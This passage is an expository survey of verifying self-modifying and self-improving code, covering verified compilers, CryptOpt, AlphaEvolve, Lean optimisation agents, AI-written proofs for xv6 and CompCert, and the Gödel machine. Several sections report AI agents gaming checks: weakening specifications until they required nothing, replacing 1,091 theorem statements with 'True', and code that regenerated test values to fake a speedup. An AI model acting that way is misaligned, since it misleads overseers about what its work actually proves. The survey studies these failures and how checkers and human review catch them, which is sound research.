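In all of these examples, one program writes a new program, which then runs separately. An AI system might instead change its own code while running. Most program verification methods can't handle that, because they assume that the code in memory stays fixed.

Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed this assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) by treating instructions as ordinary data. Suppose the instruction at address 100 adds 1 to a number, and the program later replaces it with one that adds 2. In their method, "address 100 holds *add 1*" is a fact about memory like any other, and a proof may rely on it only until the replacement makes it false. They combined this with separation logic, which tracks the parts of memory that each piece of code uses, so they could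 verify the pieces one at a time. They proved in Coq that the method is sound and applied it to working machine code. Their examples included a program that copies itself, a program that generates specialised code as it runs, and a boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and starts it.

In such examples, whoever writes the proof knows in advance either the new instructions or the procedure that generates them. An AI system that rewrites itself may produce instructions that nobody foresaw.

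A verified compiler offers a way round this, because its proof covers every program it accepts. The 2014 CakeML system read code from the user, compiled it, placed the result in memory and ran it. Kumar and colleagues based their proof on Myreen's earlier logic for self-modifying code. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023) adds a similar ability to the newer compiler. A running program can compile and execute new code, and the old and new code can share data and call each other. The new code is guaranteed to do what its source describes, even if that is harmful.

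### Why recompiling soon stops helping

A compiler that makes programs faster can also make itself faster, but if its source is fixed and deterministic, recompiling itself stops bringing improvements almost at once.

Suppose a team writes an optimising compiler with source *s* and first builds it with a simple, correct compiler c₀ that does no optimisation. The result, c₁ = c₀(*s*), produces fast programs but is slow itself. Compiling the source again with c₁ gives c₂ = c₁(*s*), which does the same job faster. Since c₁ and c₂ both behave as *s* does, they produce the same output from the same input. A third round, c₃ = c₂(*s*), therefore gives a compiler identical to c₂, byte for byte, as does every later round.

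In *Bootstrapping a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq*, Korban (2025) uses this fixed point as a final check. The compiled compiler translates its own source, and the output has to match the compiler's own machine code exactly. To save time, Tan and colleagues reduced one optimisation when the CakeML compiler compiled itself, so recompiling it once at the default settings could produce a somewhat faster version, but another round after that would change nothing.

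Further gains can come from changes to the compiler's source code, and CakeML has improved this way for years. Students, some of them undergraduates, have contributed a new memory manager and a new optimisation, each with its proof. The induction saves much less work for such changes, because each one needs its own proof of correctness.

The other possibility is a compiler that searches for the fastest translation for a fixed time, such as an hour. A faster version of the compiler can examine more candidates in that time and may find a better one. Chlipala has proposed a verified compiler with large-scale parallel search as a research challenge. Such a compiler's output would depend on how much it had time to search, so the fixed-point argument would no longer apply. The correctness theorem could still hold, as long as every candidate the compiler may choose is a correct translation.

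Even so, the gains can fade quickly. Suppose the first search makes the compiler twice as fast, and each doubling of the candidates examined makes the result 5% faster. The second search examines twice as many candidates as the first and gains 5%. The third examines only 5% more than the second and gains about a third of one percent. The compiler levels off near 2.11 times its original speed. In this simple model, the gains keep compounding only if doubling the number of candidates at least doubles the speed of the result. No compiler could sustain that forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of work.

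### When the next version should behave differently

The compiler theorem guarantees that compilation preserves what a program computes, so by itself it covers improvements in speed and memory use. Compilers such as XLA and Triton produce the code that runs large AI models, and Chlipala points out that more efficient code from them would mean fewer data centres. But a model that gives wrong answers would give the same ones after a perfect compilation.

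Making a program faster can sometimes make it more capable. A chess program with ten seconds per move may play better after recompilation because it can examine more positions in that time. The theorem still holds, since the program would make the same moves given the same positions and clock readings. But the clock readings are now different, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the new moves.

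Requiring the "same behaviour" can be too strict for AI models, even when the only aim is speed. Computers round the results of arithmetic on decimal fractions and very large numbers, so the order of operations affects the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Compilers can often speed up numerical code by reordering such sums, but not if they must satisfy a theorem that requires identical results. One experimental extension of CakeML loosens the definition of correct arithmetic to permit such optimisations. The difficulty is then deciding how much difference is acceptable.

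Leroy defines a weaker requirement, preservation of a specification, that a system with new abilities could meet. If the old program satisfies a specification, the new program must satisfy it too, but the two may otherwise behave differently. In his example, the specification is "print a prime number", so the old program can print 7 and the new one 11.

This flexibility means the proofs take more work. A compiler that preserves behaviour preserves every specification of this kind, including ones nobody has written yet. (These specifications describe single runs, so noninterference needs a separate proof, like the one by Conoly and colleagues.) With the weaker requirement, people have to choose the specification first, and Leroy warns that they may have to redo the proof if it changes. A proof that the old version meets the specification may also be of little use in proving that the new one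 does.

Compilers already change in this way when their source changes. A compiler with a new optimisation produces different machine code from its predecessor, but its output still does what the input program describes. Proof checkers can change this way too. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes Milawa, a system by Jared Davis that starts with a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect. That checker verifies a proof that a second, more powerful checker is correct, the second does the same for a third, and so on. Each checker may accept proofs that the one before it would have rejected, as long as every statement it accepts as proved is a theorem.

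In both cases, the property preserved is a precise relation between input and output that doesn't depend on how the program works inside, so the method can improve without any change to the specification. Much of what people want from a better AI system has no such description. For example, nobody has written down the exact relation between a patient's symptoms and good medical advice, so no proof can yet show that an improved medical adviser preserves it.

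## Requiring a proof for each proposed change

A verified compiler needs a new correctness proof whenever someone changes its source. An alternative is to leave whatever proposes the changes unverified and use a checker to reject any variant that lacks a proof that it meets the specification. The system then measures the remaining variants and selects the best one.

Under this arrangement, safety or correctness requires a proof, but improvement requires only a measurement. That makes sense because the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. Timing measurements are noisy, and *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 500 pairs of identical programs in which one program of each pair appeared 12% faster on average. If noise like this leads the system to choose a slow variant, it wastes some time but still gives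 correct answers.

### A power function with a fixed exponent

Chlipala's essay *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* contains a small example. The function power(*x*, *n*) computes *xⁿ* by three rules:

- If *n* is 0, return 1.
- If *n* is even, compute *y* = power(*x*, *n*/2) and return *y* · *y*.
- If *n* is odd, return *x* · power(*x*, *n* − 1).

For *n* = 13, the function calls itself with the exponents 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Along the way it performs six multiplications, one of which is *x* · 1, and thirteen tests on the exponent. Suppose an AI agent finds that half its calls use the exponent 13. It can work through everything that depends only on *n* in advance, which programmers call partial evaluation, and get a new function, power13:

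*x*² = *x* · *x*, *x*³ = *x* · *x*², *x*⁶ = *x*³ · *x*³, *x*¹² = *x*⁶ · *x*⁶, *x*¹³ = *x* · *x*¹²

This takes five multiplications and no tests on the exponent.

The equivalence proof must show that power13(*x*) = power(*x*, 13) for every *x*. It applies the three rules to the exponents 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 13 in turn. It needs only one algebraic fact, *x* · 1 = *x*, because the two functions otherwise perform the same multiplications in the same order. Tests at 0, 1 and −1 would not catch a faulty version that computed *x*¹¹.

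Another route also takes five multiplications. It computes *x*², *x*⁴ and *x*⁸, then multiplies *x*⁸ by *x*⁴ and the result by *x*. The answer is the same for integers, but the proof now needs the rule that (*a* · *b*) · *c* = *a* · (*b* · *c*). Rounding breaks that rule, so a checker that requires exact equality should reject the change for decimal fractions.

The theorem about power13 covers only one exponent, so the agent can't replace power with power13 in every case. Ye and colleagues describe a general remedy, which is to use a new function that calls power13 if *n* is 13 and the old function otherwise. The new function equals power for every *x* and *n*, but each call requires one extra test.

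### How CryptOpt finds faster code

Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *CryptOpt*, applied this method to assembly code, the human-readable form of machine code. Secure web connections rely on multiplication and squaring modulo large prime numbers. Experts often write these routines in assembly by hand, because ordinary compilers produce slower code. CryptOpt searches for fast versions automatically:

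1. Fiat Cryptography, the verified code generator that all major browsers use for parts of their security libraries, takes a general program for this arithmetic and specialises it to one prime, much as power13 specialises power. The result is a simple program without branches, together with a proof that it is correct.
2. CryptOpt translates this program into assembly. It chooses at random the order of the operations, as long as every value is ready before the code uses it, and the instruction that carries out each operation.
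3. It makes one random edit, such as moving an addition earlier or swapping one addition instruction for another that treats the carry differently.
4. It runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the actual processor, compares their median times, and discards the new version if it is slower.
5. After 200,000 edits, an equivalence checker compares the winner with the program from step 1.

The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, so that each register (a storage slot in the processor) holds an expression such as *x* + *y*. It simplifies these expressions with algebraic rules and accepts the assembly code if both programs end with the same expressions. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that any two programs the checker accepts compute the same function, so the checker rejects wrong code even if a bug in the search produces it.

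No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so a sound checker that always gives an answer has to reject some correct code. Kuepper and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by designing the checker and the search together. The checker can handle each kind of edit the search makes, so they expect it to accept every program the search selects.

CryptOpt proves only the winning variant correct. The check took between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes, depending on the routine. For the slowest routine, checking all 200,000 variants would have taken about two years. Checking only at the end works here because every edit should preserve behaviour, so the check only has to catch bugs in the search.

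The main theorem guarantees that the code computes the right values and leaves other memory alone, but it doesn't cover timing leaks. For those, the researchers give a separate pen-and-paper argument that no permitted edit makes memory addresses or branches depend on secrets.

Across nine primes and ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as the output of the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as that of Clang. It did worse on long routines, and for two of the primes its multiplication code was 2–3% slower than GCC's. It also gained little over hand-optimised code. A complete operation on Curve25519, a widely used encryption standard, took 461,000 processor cycles with CryptOpt's code and 455,000 with the best hand-optimised code in the OpenSSL library. But CryptOpt set speed records on Intel's then newest processors, because it adapts to new hardware by timing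 code on it and needs no model of the chip. *CRYPTONITE* (2025) starts from the same Fiat Cryptography programs and uses verified rewriting to search for good designs for specialised chips.

### AlphaEvolve and evolution against tests

Most systems that evolve code don't require proofs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores each result. Language models suggest edits based on earlier attempts and their scores. The evaluation function runs each edited program, and the best ones become starting points for further edits.

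How the user sets up the task determines whether the results are correct. For example, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and this rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already identified as able to run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but wouldn't break anything. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made a key routine 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The choice of blocks doesn't change the mathematical operation. Both tasks resemble Chlipala's menu, because people fixed a set of acceptable options and AlphaEvolve searched within it.

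AlphaEvolve has also edited compiler output directly, where its changes could introduce mistakes. It made the routine that computes the "attention" step in language models 32% faster. The team tested each edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. A proof checker could be used for that final confirmation instead.

AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up the training of its own successors. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said this feedback loop took months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips.

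*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) extends the method to entire codebases of hundreds of files, and the Darwin Gödel Machine applies it to the code of the agent that makes the edits. *AsmEvo* (2026) resembles CryptOpt but uses a language model instead of random edits and tests instead of proof. The model generates candidate changes to assembly code for graphics processors, and a separate program rebuilds, tests and times each one, so the check doesn't rely on the model's own assessment.

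Tests can let a lot of wrong code through. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-processor routines that one optimisation system had accepted. In another system, an apparent sixfold speedup came from code that regenerated the test values instead of storing them.

### Language models that propose and provers that decide

Chlipala suggested replacing CryptOpt's random edits with edits proposed by a language model and using the verified checker to accept or reject them. Ye and colleagues built something similar for Lean, a language for both writing programs and proving theorems about them. Their agent, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol, receives a function *f* and has to return a faster function *g* with a proof that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every valid *x*. Lean checks the proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent can't alter *f* or add a convenient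 axiom. The old function serves as the specification, so people don't have to write one.

The agent produced faster versions with valid proofs for 156 of 189 test functions. The median gain was only 12%, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast, and some of the changes were new algorithms. One function looked for an element that makes up more than half of a list by counting every element first. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the list's length, and it runs 3.74 times as fast. Its proof relies on the fact that two different elements can't both make up more than half of the list.

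They then had agents translate real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and optimised 17 of them. The optimising agent found 92 faster functions, all with proofs. These functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but whole applications gained only 12%, because they spend much of their time in other code. The optimised Lean applications were still roughly seven times slower than the originals.

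The proofs cover only the step from one Lean version of a program to the next, which is the step a self-improving system would repeat. They don't show that the Lean translations match the original programs, which is supported only by tests, and users have to trust Lean's compiler.

An agent can't tell from a failed proof attempt whether its new code is wrong or merely hard to prove correct. A gate that requires proofs can therefore reject many correct changes. According to Ye and colleagues, the automatic checker Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs of LLM-Vectorizer, a system in which a language model rewrites code. Adding a more lenient judge can cause the gate to accept incorrect changes. T-LLM, which combines an automatic checker with a language model's verdict, has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

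In *AutoICE* (2025), language models turn a plain-language requirement into C programs with formal annotations, then combine and mutate these programs until an automatic verifier accepts one. Because the models also write the annotations, someone still has to check that the annotations express the original requirement.

#### Checking during the search or after it

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used language models to design spacecraft controllers. One task was to dock without exceeding a speed limit. The language model chooses the numbers in a control law and in a certificate, a formula whose value must shrink at every step, proving that the spacecraft will arrive. A program checks the certificate with exact arithmetic in milliseconds, and Lean confirms the best designs. A design's score is the docking time that its certificate guarantees. Here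 the proof covers the improvement as well as safety, but only within a simplified model of the spacecraft's motion.

The median guaranteed times were 38.5 seconds with GPT-6 Astra and 38 seconds with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 52 seconds for the best standard method. A conventional optimiser that chose certificates for the same goal reached 40 seconds, so most of the advantage came from choosing good certificates rather than from using a language model.

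In a separate experiment with random edits, Jain and colleagues tested how much the timing of checks matters. Every run produced new certified designs when the search kept candidates with valid certificates as starting points, but no run did without this rule. The researchers then looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers that the unchecked search had produced, and found them for only two. CryptOpt could leave its proof to the end because its edits preserve behaviour by design. A self-improving system that makes more ambitious changes may have to check them as it goes to avoid ending up with designs that nobody can prove safe.

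### Code that arrives with its proof

In all these systems, one organisation runs both the proposer and the checker. Proof-carrying code separates them. George Necula developed it in the 1990s for people who want to run code from a source they don't trust. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "the program touches only the memory it has been given". The producer sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer works out from the program itself what must be proved, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the check succeeds. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check and the receiver rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

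The receiver needs a proof about the machine code that will run, but programmers usually reason about source code. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes two kinds of compiler that solve this problem. A certified compiler, such as CompCert, has itself been proven correct. A certifying compiler has not, but it translates the program's proof along with the program, so each piece of machine code comes with its own proof. Some certifying compilers do this with types, which are labels for the kind of value each part of memory holds. They keep these labels in the assembly code, where a simple program can check them.

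This difference matters for a system that rewrites itself because a certifying compiler can change without a new correctness proof each time. Receivers check what it produces and reject the output if a change has broken the compiler. CryptOpt combines the two approaches. Its search can change at any time, but its checker has been proved correct, so any change to the checker requires a new proof.

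Chlipala expects AI agents to trade skills in this way, as pieces of code that a buyer can install at once, even from a competitor. Digital signatures wouldn't be enough for such a market, because they show who sent the code but not what it does. His example is event-stream, a popular JavaScript package in which a new maintainer hid malicious code that acted only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can do while it runs, offers some protection, but it slows the program down, usually can't stop leaks through timing, and often can only halt a program that misbehaves.

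Proof-carrying code would have stopped the event-stream attack only if the policy had restricted which data the package could read and where it could send them. Most early work on proof-carrying code dealt with memory safety, but JavaScript programs are already memory-safe, so a proof of memory safety would have been valid for the malicious version too. The package's users would have had to see the need for a data policy before the attack.

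### Proof as a test of fitness

Chlipala argues that proof is a faster and safer test of fitness than experience. Natural selection can take an animal's whole life to expose a weakness, and it tests only the situations the animal meets. A proof covers every situation in the model before the program runs. Rivals who recheck the proof can also adopt each other's improvements without repeating the analysis.

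Proof is faster than waiting for a program to fail in use, but it usually isn't faster than testing. CryptOpt needed roughly 0.03 seconds to create and time a variant, which is less than its quickest proof check. Its checker also constructs its own proofs, whereas in most domains someone has to find them, and how well AI systems can do that is a separate question. A proof check also gives only a yes or a no, so a search can't use it to determine which of two rejected candidates is closer to success. CryptOpt uses its timings to guide the search, and the docking experiments use the guaranteed docking time. Proof therefore works better as a filter than as a score, except where the quantity to improve is itself a provable number.

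The main objection is that a search will find programs that exploit gaps in the specification. A programmer who overlooks a requirement may still satisfy it by habit or luck. A search that keeps the fastest candidate is less likely to do so, because dropping an unstated requirement often makes a program faster. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 meets the specification but runs faster because it skips something people wanted. Among 200,000 candidates, about 20 would have this flaw, and the winner may well be one of them.

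Using the old program as the specification removes much of this danger, since the new program must give the same output for every input. But this requirement doesn't cover running time. The agent's function that stops counting early returns the same element as the old one, but its running time depends more on the order of the list. If the list contained secret votes in the order people cast them, the faster function could leak information about that order even though the equivalence proof was valid. And, as with compilers, equality can't serve as the specification when the aim is new behaviour.

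Chlipala answers that specifications will become easier to obtain as more software serves other software. When a program needs a faster part, it can copy the specification from its own code, as power13 inherits its meaning from power. This seems right for such parts, but the first specification has to come from people, and Chlipala concedes that writing it will be at least as hard as it is now. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve in their own fields spent many months discovering hidden constraints that they had to add before it produced valid solutions. With a proof checker in place of the evaluator, they would still have had to discover those constraints and then state them in a formal language.

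## How much proof AI systems can write

Requiring proofs for code changes is practical only if someone can write the proofs as fast as the system changes. For most of the history of formal verification, a proof took much longer to write than the program it covered, and updating the proof after the program changed could take months.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-documented example is the operating-system kernel seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and consists of 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 20 went into the proof, including about nine for tools and libraries that a later project could reuse. The abstract specification took only about four person-months.

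The effort needed to update the proof depended less on the length of a code change than on how much of the proof relied on the code it altered. When the team added a system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took one person less than a week. Adding single-use permissions for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke several of the invariants the team had proved about permissions, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The team put this at 17% of the original proof effort, apparently counting only part of the total. At that rate, a system that made one such interface change every month would need a dozen experts to keep its proof up to date.

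### Small programs and hard theorems

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked language models to write both the program and the proof that it meets its specification. Counting a task as solved if any of nine models succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, leave many small proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself.

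A year later, agents can complete most or all of the tasks in the older Lean benchmarks. VERINA consists of 189 small programming tasks, and the best proof score in the 2025 paper that introduced it was 4.9%. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model as a team of agents without extra training. EasyProver settled all 189 tasks, meaning that it proved each statement either true or false. It also settled 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, a benchmark taken from existing verification projects, on which general-purpose models had earlier scored less than 2%. On CLEVER, another set of small Lean tasks, it settled 113 of the 143 that still work in a current version of Lean.

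AI systems can also find and formalise difficult mathematical arguments. EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult university competition, and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In research mathematics, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October 2026, many with machine-checkable proofs. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and comes with a Lean version.

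But EasyProver did much worse on a new set of statements about fairly ordinary programs. Ganguly and colleagues had an agent solve programming-contest problems in Rust and used a tool to translate the solutions into Lean. Another agent then wrote properties of these programs to be proved. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that explicitly specified how a function's outputs must relate to its inputs. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI system wrote them, so the success rate on true statements could be somewhat higher.

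A competition problem usually takes a few lines to state and uses long-settled concepts, for which Lean's mathematical library already has many useful theorems. The hard part is finding the right idea. Proofs about software need fewer deep ideas but many more steps. In the translated Rust programs, every addition might overflow and every list access might fall outside the list, so a proof has to rule out each of these failures separately. Software proofs also often rely on definitions that exist nowhere else and that a programmer may soon change. Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove, but for most software nobody has written that down.

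Larger programs add the problem of keeping everything consistent. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real software repositories, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the repositories. Its failures cluster in the harder repositories, where many specifications depend on the same few invariants and the agent never finds them. If the failures were spread evenly, the agent would almost never complete a repository with the average 63 specifications. In the other runs, agents met 84% of the specifications that needed no helper theorem, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

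Agents could also make the proofs easier by writing simpler programs. In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one and proved that it met all the same specifications. This is legitimate, but a self-improving system that did it regularly would complete more proofs and run more slowly.

### Whole programs in 2026

Three projects from 2026 went well beyond benchmark tasks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Wang and colleagues used agents to move the verified compiler CompCert, including its proofs, from Rocq to Lean. Paraskevopoulou had Claude prove one stage of CertiCoq (also known as CertiRocq), the compiler for Rocq's own language, correct (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026).

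| Project | Size | Time | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | 6,657 lines of code, about 1.27 million lines of agent-written specifications and proofs | 102 days | Two researchers, 6,058 prompts |
| CompCert in Lean (Wang and colleagues) | 149,038 lines of Rocq to port, 4,908 proof obligations | About six weeks | One expert, 1,071 messages |
| One CertiCoq stage (Paraskevopoulou) | About 7,800 lines of proof | About 96 hours | Guidance and review, no proof writing |

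The main xv6 theorem is about what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds however the processor cores interleave their work, and it covers power failures. The proof is about the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proof also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds, or that one program's secrets can't leak to another.

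Two people working full-time for 102 days is a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 for the seL4 proof. This comparison somewhat overstates how much effort the agents saved, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had much better tools than the seL4 team and proved different properties. The agents wrote about 190 lines for every line of kernel code, compared with 27 in seL4. The extra length creates little extra work for people, because agents wrote the proof and a computer checks it, as with seL4.

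The xv6 project spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, not including rented computers. Verification is still slow. The project verified about 65 lines of existing code a day, including the time spent building its framework, whereas a coding agent can write that much unverified code in minutes. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026), which describes building another compiler with Claude, likewise reports that the agent spent nearly all its working time searching for proofs.

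The agents that ported CompCert needed little technical help. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages suggested how to solve a technical problem, and most of the rest organised the work. But the agents had a complete set of definitions, theorems and proofs to follow. For the CertiCoq proof, Claude also had an example to follow, a 5,300-line proof of a similar stage that had taken experts several months. The xv6 work had no such example, and the researchers were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the intermediate layers of the proof.

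### Repairing a proof after a change

A change to a program can break its proof even if the program still meets its specification. Updating the old proof to fit the new code is called proof repair, and it was the main obstacle to frequent changes to seL4.

The xv6 project provides the best measurements of how much agents have reduced this work. Its theorem is about one exact piece of machine code, so almost any edit breaks many proofs, because recompiling moves instructions to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times and had usable records for 25 of the updates. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The 25 repairs took 39.5 hours in total, less than 2% of the agents' total working time.

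Most of these repairs were mechanical, since only addresses had changed. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the kernel had a new check and its specification also had to change. An update to the mathematical model of the processor took 10.9 hours.

Other measurements support this but cover narrower tasks. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examines proofs that break when someone reorganises a program. Adding one name to the proof fixed 109 of the 139 failures for which that repair was possible. This suggests that many breakages are easy to fix, but it isn't a success rate for proof repair in general. The older *CASP* (2025) reports a much weaker result, with language models repairing 177 of 888 C files that had failed verification (19.9%). Some of those files may have been badly written, and the models had seen few examples of the annotation language.

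Wang and colleagues tested something closer to a self-improving system. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active working time to improve the Lean version of CompCert while keeping its correctness theorem. Without help after the initial instructions, the model produced 106 versions of the compiler that passed a full proof check, and it added three new optimisations, each with a proof. Programs compiled with the best version took 11.7% less time to run than with the original CompCert. Programs compiled with GCC, an ordinary unverified compiler, took about 20% less.

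The same model working on the Rocq version completed only 40 full builds and achieved a 2.3% reduction. With one trial on each version, it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to Lean.

So for programs of this size, proofs can keep up with daily changes as long as the specification stays fixed. Checking time is also manageable, since a complete check of the xv6 project takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and a later version that an agent translated into Lean takes about a fifth as long. There is little comparable evidence for much larger programs, and Ye, Lou and colleagues list maintenance of verified code as a subject for future benchmarks.

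### Proving a specification and writing the right one

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) separates three tasks: writing a formal specification from a person's request, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. A proof checker can catch mistakes only in the code and the proof.

The specification was a small part of the work for seL4, but changing specifications was the slowest part of developing the xv6 proof. When the researchers tried to prove the theorem about `echo`, they found that their specifications for the kernel's system calls were too weak. They strengthened the specifications, tried again, and found another gap. Each round took about an hour. They found more of these gaps at once by having several agents criticise a design before anyone attempted the proof.

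Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to simplify its proof, in some cases until the specification required nothing. The researchers reduced this by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clearer what an agent was allowed to edit.

A more serious mistake lasted much longer. The project had a theorem that files remain safe after a crash, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. It therefore proved nothing about files that existed when the power failed. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished.

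The CompCert port had a similar problem on a larger scale. When the agents first translated its theorems into Lean, they replaced 1,091 statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The code still compiled. Wang and colleagues caught this by having other agents compare each statement with the original before the main proof work began. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements used about 59% of the project's tokens (the units of text that language models process), more than writing the proofs did. A newly designed system would have no original to compare with.

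People also make many such mistakes. Human experts wrote CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, but *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) judged 80 of them wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions in their own benchmark and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses only three of that benchmark's Lean collections and leaves out six others because of their specifications.

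The CLEVER audit also shows that proofs have improved much more than specifications. In the original evaluation, AI systems completed one of the 161 tasks from start to finish. In the audit, the best agent completed up to 96.2% of the tasks with sound specifications. The agents wrote specifications that seemed acceptable for 87% to 98.8% of all tasks, depending on the model. That is better than humans have done on this benchmark, but the agents themselves judged which were acceptable, with only partial human review.

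For 13 tasks, the agents' specification and the human one differed, but both were reasonable readings of the same English description. Asking Claude to write down every reasonable reading helped very little. On 105 tasks where it hadn't yet matched the reference, it produced 290 candidate specifications, and only 15 matched. A person would still have to decide which reading was intended.

AI-written specifications look much worse when the program is faulty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote specifications for incorrect C programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both valid in form and consistent with the original requirement. Many of the other specifications had syntax errors or led to inconclusive checks, so not all of them were harmful. But some accepted the faulty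 program, more often because the model had followed the bug than because the specification was too weak. If a self-improving system derived its specification from its own code in this way, a gate could certify its bugs as correct behaviour.

Several papers warn against treating a successful proof as evidence of a good specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a model may also quietly change the program to fit the specification it wrote. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) recommends checking separately whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the specification is properly tied to the program, and whether the specification matches what people meant.

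One way to test a specification is to give it wrong answers and see whether it rejects them. A specification for sorting, for example, should reject an empty list as the output for 3, 1, 2. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a study in which running specifications on concrete examples caught errors that an AI judge had missed. Such tests need few resources and a gate could run them automatically, but they find only the omissions that their examples expose.

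## Systems that must justify their own successors

In the systems described so far, people chose the specification and a separate checker enforced it. A more ambitious design requires the system to prove that its next version is better, even if that version will evaluate all later changes. Mathematical logic limits what such a system can prove about its successors.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its own software as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains an ordinary program for acting in the world and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. The searcher starts from axioms about:

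- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher, written out bit by bit
- the environment, meaning whatever its designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs
- the utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life
- arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols, so that it can reason with the other axioms

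A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

The searcher looks for a program, *switchprog*, that would rewrite the software, together with a proof of a statement of this form:

utility of running *switchprog* at time *t* > utility of leaving the software alone at time *t*

If the machine finds both before time *t*, it runs *switchprog*. The rewrite may even replace the utility function, if the new one is better according to the old one.

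Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". This holds even though the machine accepts the first rewrite that beats the current software, because leaving the software alone means continuing the search. The right-hand side therefore already includes the value of any better rewrites the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the statement would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it.

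The theorem assumes that people can state the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. A rewrite is "globally optimal" if making it now is better than waiting for the current proof searcher to find another. It doesn't have to be better than every possible program, so a mediocre rewrite can be globally optimal if the searcher would take a thousand years to find an excellent one.

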